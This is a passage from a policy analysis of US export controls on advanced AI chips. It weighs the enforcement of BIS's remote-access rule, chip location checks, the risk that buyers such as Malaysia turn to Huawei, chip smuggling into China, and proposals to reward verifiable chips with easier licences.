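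Vendors can also redesign their products, lobby, or give up a market. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits, and it shows no sign of wanting a court case. Huang told the Senate that the government sets policy and that the company's responsibility is to "comply fully".

BIS may still struggle to use its powers. The agency said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). An unnamed cloud executive told the Financial Times that the rule came without guidance and that nobody knew how to apply for a licence (Inquisitr, *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports*, 2026). Monthly checks on hundreds of thousands of chips would add to the workload of an already understaffed agency.

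### What the US can enforce abroad

BIS claims authority over a chip wherever it goes. Under the November rule, the owner or operator of a foreign data centre needs a licence if it starts providing more than the permitted amount of computing to Chinese companies. This applies even if someone else imported the chips or they were built into a foreign-made machine. If the Malaysian company bought its 1,000 H100s from a local distributor and rents 800 of them to a Chinese laboratory without applying for a licence, it breaks American law even though it never dealt with an American company.

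American officials cannot search the company's data centre, seize its chips or question its staff without Malaysia's permission. In practice, BIS can penalise the company by restricting future exports to the data centre or by putting the company on the Entity List, which means suppliers need a US licence to send it goods covered by American export rules. On 25 November BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had leased Nvidia chips to Chinese customers.

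The threats against governments are broader. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system as possible consequences. Import restrictions could hurt factories unrelated to AI. A host state can legally turn away American inspectors, but doing so openly could have serious consequences. Governments are more likely to resist by cooperating slowly, since they can leave a request for a site visit unanswered for months without refusing it.

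### The argument that buyers will leave

CSIS makes the fullest case that strict controls will drive customers away. For the controls to defeat themselves, four things have to be true:

1. Foreign buyers see the controls as US leverage over them.
2. They can get other chips that do the job.
3. Those chips expose them to less foreign leverage.
4. The lost sales harm the US more than the controls help it.

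Whether buyers see a control as US leverage over them depends on the control. An operating licence that Washington could decline to renew is plainly leverage, and the UAE walked away from the F-35 deal over similar limits on how it could use the jets. But outside China, most warnings about location checks come from American analysts and lobbyists, and buyers have said very little.

Some of the most exposed customers have accepted far greater dependence than a location check would create, since a check cannot cut anyone off. Chinese laboratories rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asia from cloud companies, which can cut off a tenant in minutes. Inquisitr, which compiles its stories with AI tools and cites the technology site Engadget here, reports that Chinese demand drove a boom in data-centre building in the region.

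### How good the Chinese alternative is

Malaysia is the most concrete test of whether a buyer could switch to rival chips. In September 2026, it was leaning towards Huawei's AI chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The project is meant to give the country more control over national data. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* identifies the chip as the Ascend 910C and the project's manager as Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked company. Malaysia had not announced a supplier by 8 September, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026).

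Huawei's chips were still well behind Nvidia's, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a longer version of the Bloomberg story. Trump administration officials had warned governments the year before against buying Huawei's chips. A person familiar with the discussions said Malaysia regarded the choice as purely commercial. If Malaysia went ahead, it would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. This implies that no Gulf government was known to have done so by September, though private companies may have bought some.

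The project is modest. Bloomberg's sources did not know how many chips Malaysia would buy, but at Burga's figure of $25,000 per H100, the whole budget would buy fewer than 20,000. Humain plans to install roughly 27,000 with Nvidia. Inquisitr puts Nvidia's 2025 revenue through its Singapore subsidiary at $104 billion, up 72% from the year before. Some of those chips probably went elsewhere, because the figure is based on where Nvidia recorded the sales, not where it delivered the goods. Malaysia's project is worth about 0.5% of that revenue. Foreign customers were not leaving Nvidia in the year when Congress proposed compulsory location checks and China accused the company of hiding backdoors.

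Huawei may also have trouble filling large foreign orders. The US restricts its access to foreign chipmaking tools. CSIS cites an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. If so, much of Huawei's past supply depended on deceiving TSMC, and foreign governments could not rely on that source for spare parts or repeat orders. Foreign buyers would also compete with Chinese companies, which want Huawei's chips partly because Beijing is steering them away from Nvidia's.

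The reports about Malaysia came two months before the remote-access rule and Nvidia's location requirement, so Malaysia's government cannot have been reacting to either. It may have been worried about American restrictions in general, but the project's stated purpose concerns control of data.

Events since then have given Huawei a better sales argument. On 26 November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026), an AFP story. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia and its partners were working out how to comply with a new licence requirement for those countries, which is unrelated to any on-chip mechanism. A Malaysian company has much more reason to consider Huawei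 if it cannot buy Nvidia chips at all than if it can buy them with a monthly ping, though the ping also gives it some reason.

### China's companies and their government

Smuggling shows that Chinese companies want Nvidia chips even when both governments restrict them. Lohn (2026), who leads a team at CSET, told a congressional commission in April 2026 that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of AI chips despite American and Chinese restrictions (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He also noted that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had told the Senate that month that China had not yet bought any of the chips the US had recently agreed to sell. Chinese buyers were therefore taking legal risks to get Nvidia hardware while their government held back the legal supply. The trade was still going on in December, when Huang told senators he believed that smugglers were taking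 computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

This is good evidence that Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, but poor evidence that they would accept tracking, because a smuggler can keep a chip from reporting to anyone. Their rentals in South-East Asia are better evidence of what they will put up with to get computing power.

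Lohn suggests that China's leaders may fear relying on technology that a foreign power could cut off in a crisis, and that they accept shortages to help Chinese chipmakers. He also thinks that China, unlike the US, aims to offer cheap, freely available AI models that are good enough for many uses. A country with that aim can tolerate slower chips more easily than one trying to build the most capable model.

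The first three parts of the argument therefore hold best for the Chinese government, which has a domestic alternative that gives foreign governments less leverage. But after the H20 episode, Beijing would want that alternative even if no American chip could report its location. Lost Chinese sales are also a weak objection to controls meant to keep chips out of China.

Nvidia has more to lose than the US government if checks stop chip smuggling, because it is paid for a chip whether or not someone later smuggles it. CNAS's median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which would be worth $3.5 billion at $25,000 each. Nvidia would lose some of that revenue if the smuggling stopped, while the government would have achieved its aim.

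### Buyers in the Gulf

Huawei wants to sell to data centres from South-East Asia to the Middle East, according to the Bloomberg story. Its effort to win a contract for an Egyptian government AI data centre led the Trump administration to work on a rival bid. Egypt is outside the Gulf, but its case shows that a buyer can gain from a Chinese offer without accepting it.

For G42, accepting an offer from Huawei would mean bringing back the kind of equipment it removed to win American supplies. It would also expose the company to Beijing's influence, because Huawei would supply the updates and spare parts for its chips, and Beijing could pressure Huawei much as Washington can pressure Nvidia. A buyer could divide its work between the two suppliers so that neither government could stop all of it, but it would then have to maintain two sets of hardware and might lose American approval. Gulf buyers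 are much more likely to bargain over the terms of US supply than to leave US suppliers.

### US allies

CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if buyers come to distrust American chips, because customers may see these companies' products as less political. It does not claim that the products are better. Its evidence is mostly analogies to the F-35 and the Clipper chip, and it does not identify an allied customer that has replaced Nvidia's chips because of location checks.

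A rival would need a lot of money and time. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million for one recent generation of manufacturing and more than $700 million for the next. Malaysia's whole project budget would not cover the cheaper design. The finished chip might also still be under American control. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, and the November rule kept the worldwide reach of the version for advanced chips. A French company whose chips came from a factory using American equipment could therefore need BIS's permission to export them.

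Manufacturers could respond by removing American parts and tools from their supply chains over a decade or more. Burga calls this "designing out" and considers it a long-term risk of broad export bans. The worry is reasonable, but designing out would take too long to give a German data centre an alternative in 2027.

Allies' own privacy and data-location laws give them a stronger way to refuse US controls. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to accommodate those laws, so Germany, for example, could keep buying Nvidia's chips on better terms without needing a rival supplier.

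### What lost sales would cost the US

The checks would cost Nvidia little. CSIS estimates that it would need a firmware update costing less than $1 million and 100 to 500 landmark servers costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread across the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence already covered in November, the servers would cost at most $125 per chip a year. That would barely affect the price, so if customers leave, it will be because they distrust the checks.

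If American vendors lost customers, the US would lose influence as well as money. Huang's first principle in his Senate testimony was that the country is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. A data centre full of Huawei chips would not respond to American landmark servers or need American updates. The US would know less about it than about a data centre whose Nvidia chips had no checks.

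Supporters of the checks think the risk is worth taking. Lohn argues that the chips are valuable enough to justify some sacrifice, even if the rules burden American designers and some smugglers evade them. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Dorsey (2026) stresses that exporters would only have to detect and report possible diversion and could choose their own method. This does limit the demand on companies, but a foreign government may care more about who receives the reports.

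So far, the argument that buyers will leave is weak against location checks. No customer is known to have switched suppliers because of one, but Nvidia's requirement was only five days old on 5 December, too recent to show much. The argument is stronger against controls that disable chips, because a single use against a lawful customer would frighten other buyers. It is also fairly strong against licence rules that cover whole countries, since these can leave honest companies with nothing to buy.

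### Rewarding checks with easier licences

Burga proposes giving secure chips better access to foreign markets. He wrote his proposal for the Biden-era diffusion rule, which let a company in a middle-tier country receive up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. In countries with a high risk of smuggling, he would cut that limit to 200 but keep it at 1,700 for chip models that BIS had certified as "High Security".

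To qualify, the vendor would have to prove that the mechanism either let BIS easily and regularly verify that the chip had not moved to a forbidden country or made the chip much less useful for forbidden work. The vendor would also have to prove that the mechanism resisted tampering or revealed it. BIS would certify each chip model once instead of examining every shipment.

CSIS proposes a gentler version, in which customers who volunteer for verification would receive American technology under simpler conditions. Repeat violators would still face penalties.

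Burga's precedent is a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The large American cloud companies now offer and advertise storage that meets the standard. The comparison is encouraging, but it makes location checks look more appealing to buyers than they are. Customers already wanted encryption because it protected their own data, whereas a location check mainly reassures the US government. Buyers may therefore accept the check only as long as they are rewarded for it.

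Whether an offer of secure chips amounts to pressure also depends on what the buyer could get before. Under Burga's original plan, a Malaysian company that refused secure chips would lose 1,500 of the 1,700 chips it could otherwise have received, and it could fairly call that pressure. BIS has since abolished most of the diffusion rule and now requires a licence for advanced chips going to any Malaysian company without an American parent. For such a company, permission to buy even a few hundred checked chips without a licence would be a gain.

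BIS could release the chips in stages to limit the damage from fraud. For example, the Malaysian company might receive 200 without a licence, and another 200 each month as long as all the earlier chips passed their checks. It would have its 1,000 chips four months after the first delivery. A front company that moved its first batch to Shenzhen would get only 200 chips, worth $5 million, before BIS stopped deliveries over the missed checks. A smuggler could leave the chips in place until the last batch arrived, so BIS would still need to know who the buyer was.

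Honest buyers would want some protection too. Burga would let BIS withdraw a model's certification if someone found a way around its security. The Malaysian company could then lose its easier access because someone else had found a flaw. BIS could promise to give the vendor time to repair the flaw first, and to apply any withdrawal only to future shipments.

Easier licences would satisfy host governments less, because they benefit the company that buys the chips. Malaysia's government might still object to an American agency collecting reports from data centres on its territory. CSIS recommends developing common standards with allies and partners, which would at least give some governments a part in writing the rules. The US could also share the results of checks with the host state where they take place, which would help it catch smugglers who break its laws.

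Burga would not offer the arrangement to China. Elsewhere, it could probably get consent for location checks, which are little burden to an honest buyer. It is much less likely to get consent for the performance limits that Burga would also accept as a qualification. A government that fears losing its data centres in a dispute with Washington would want more than a faster licence in return.
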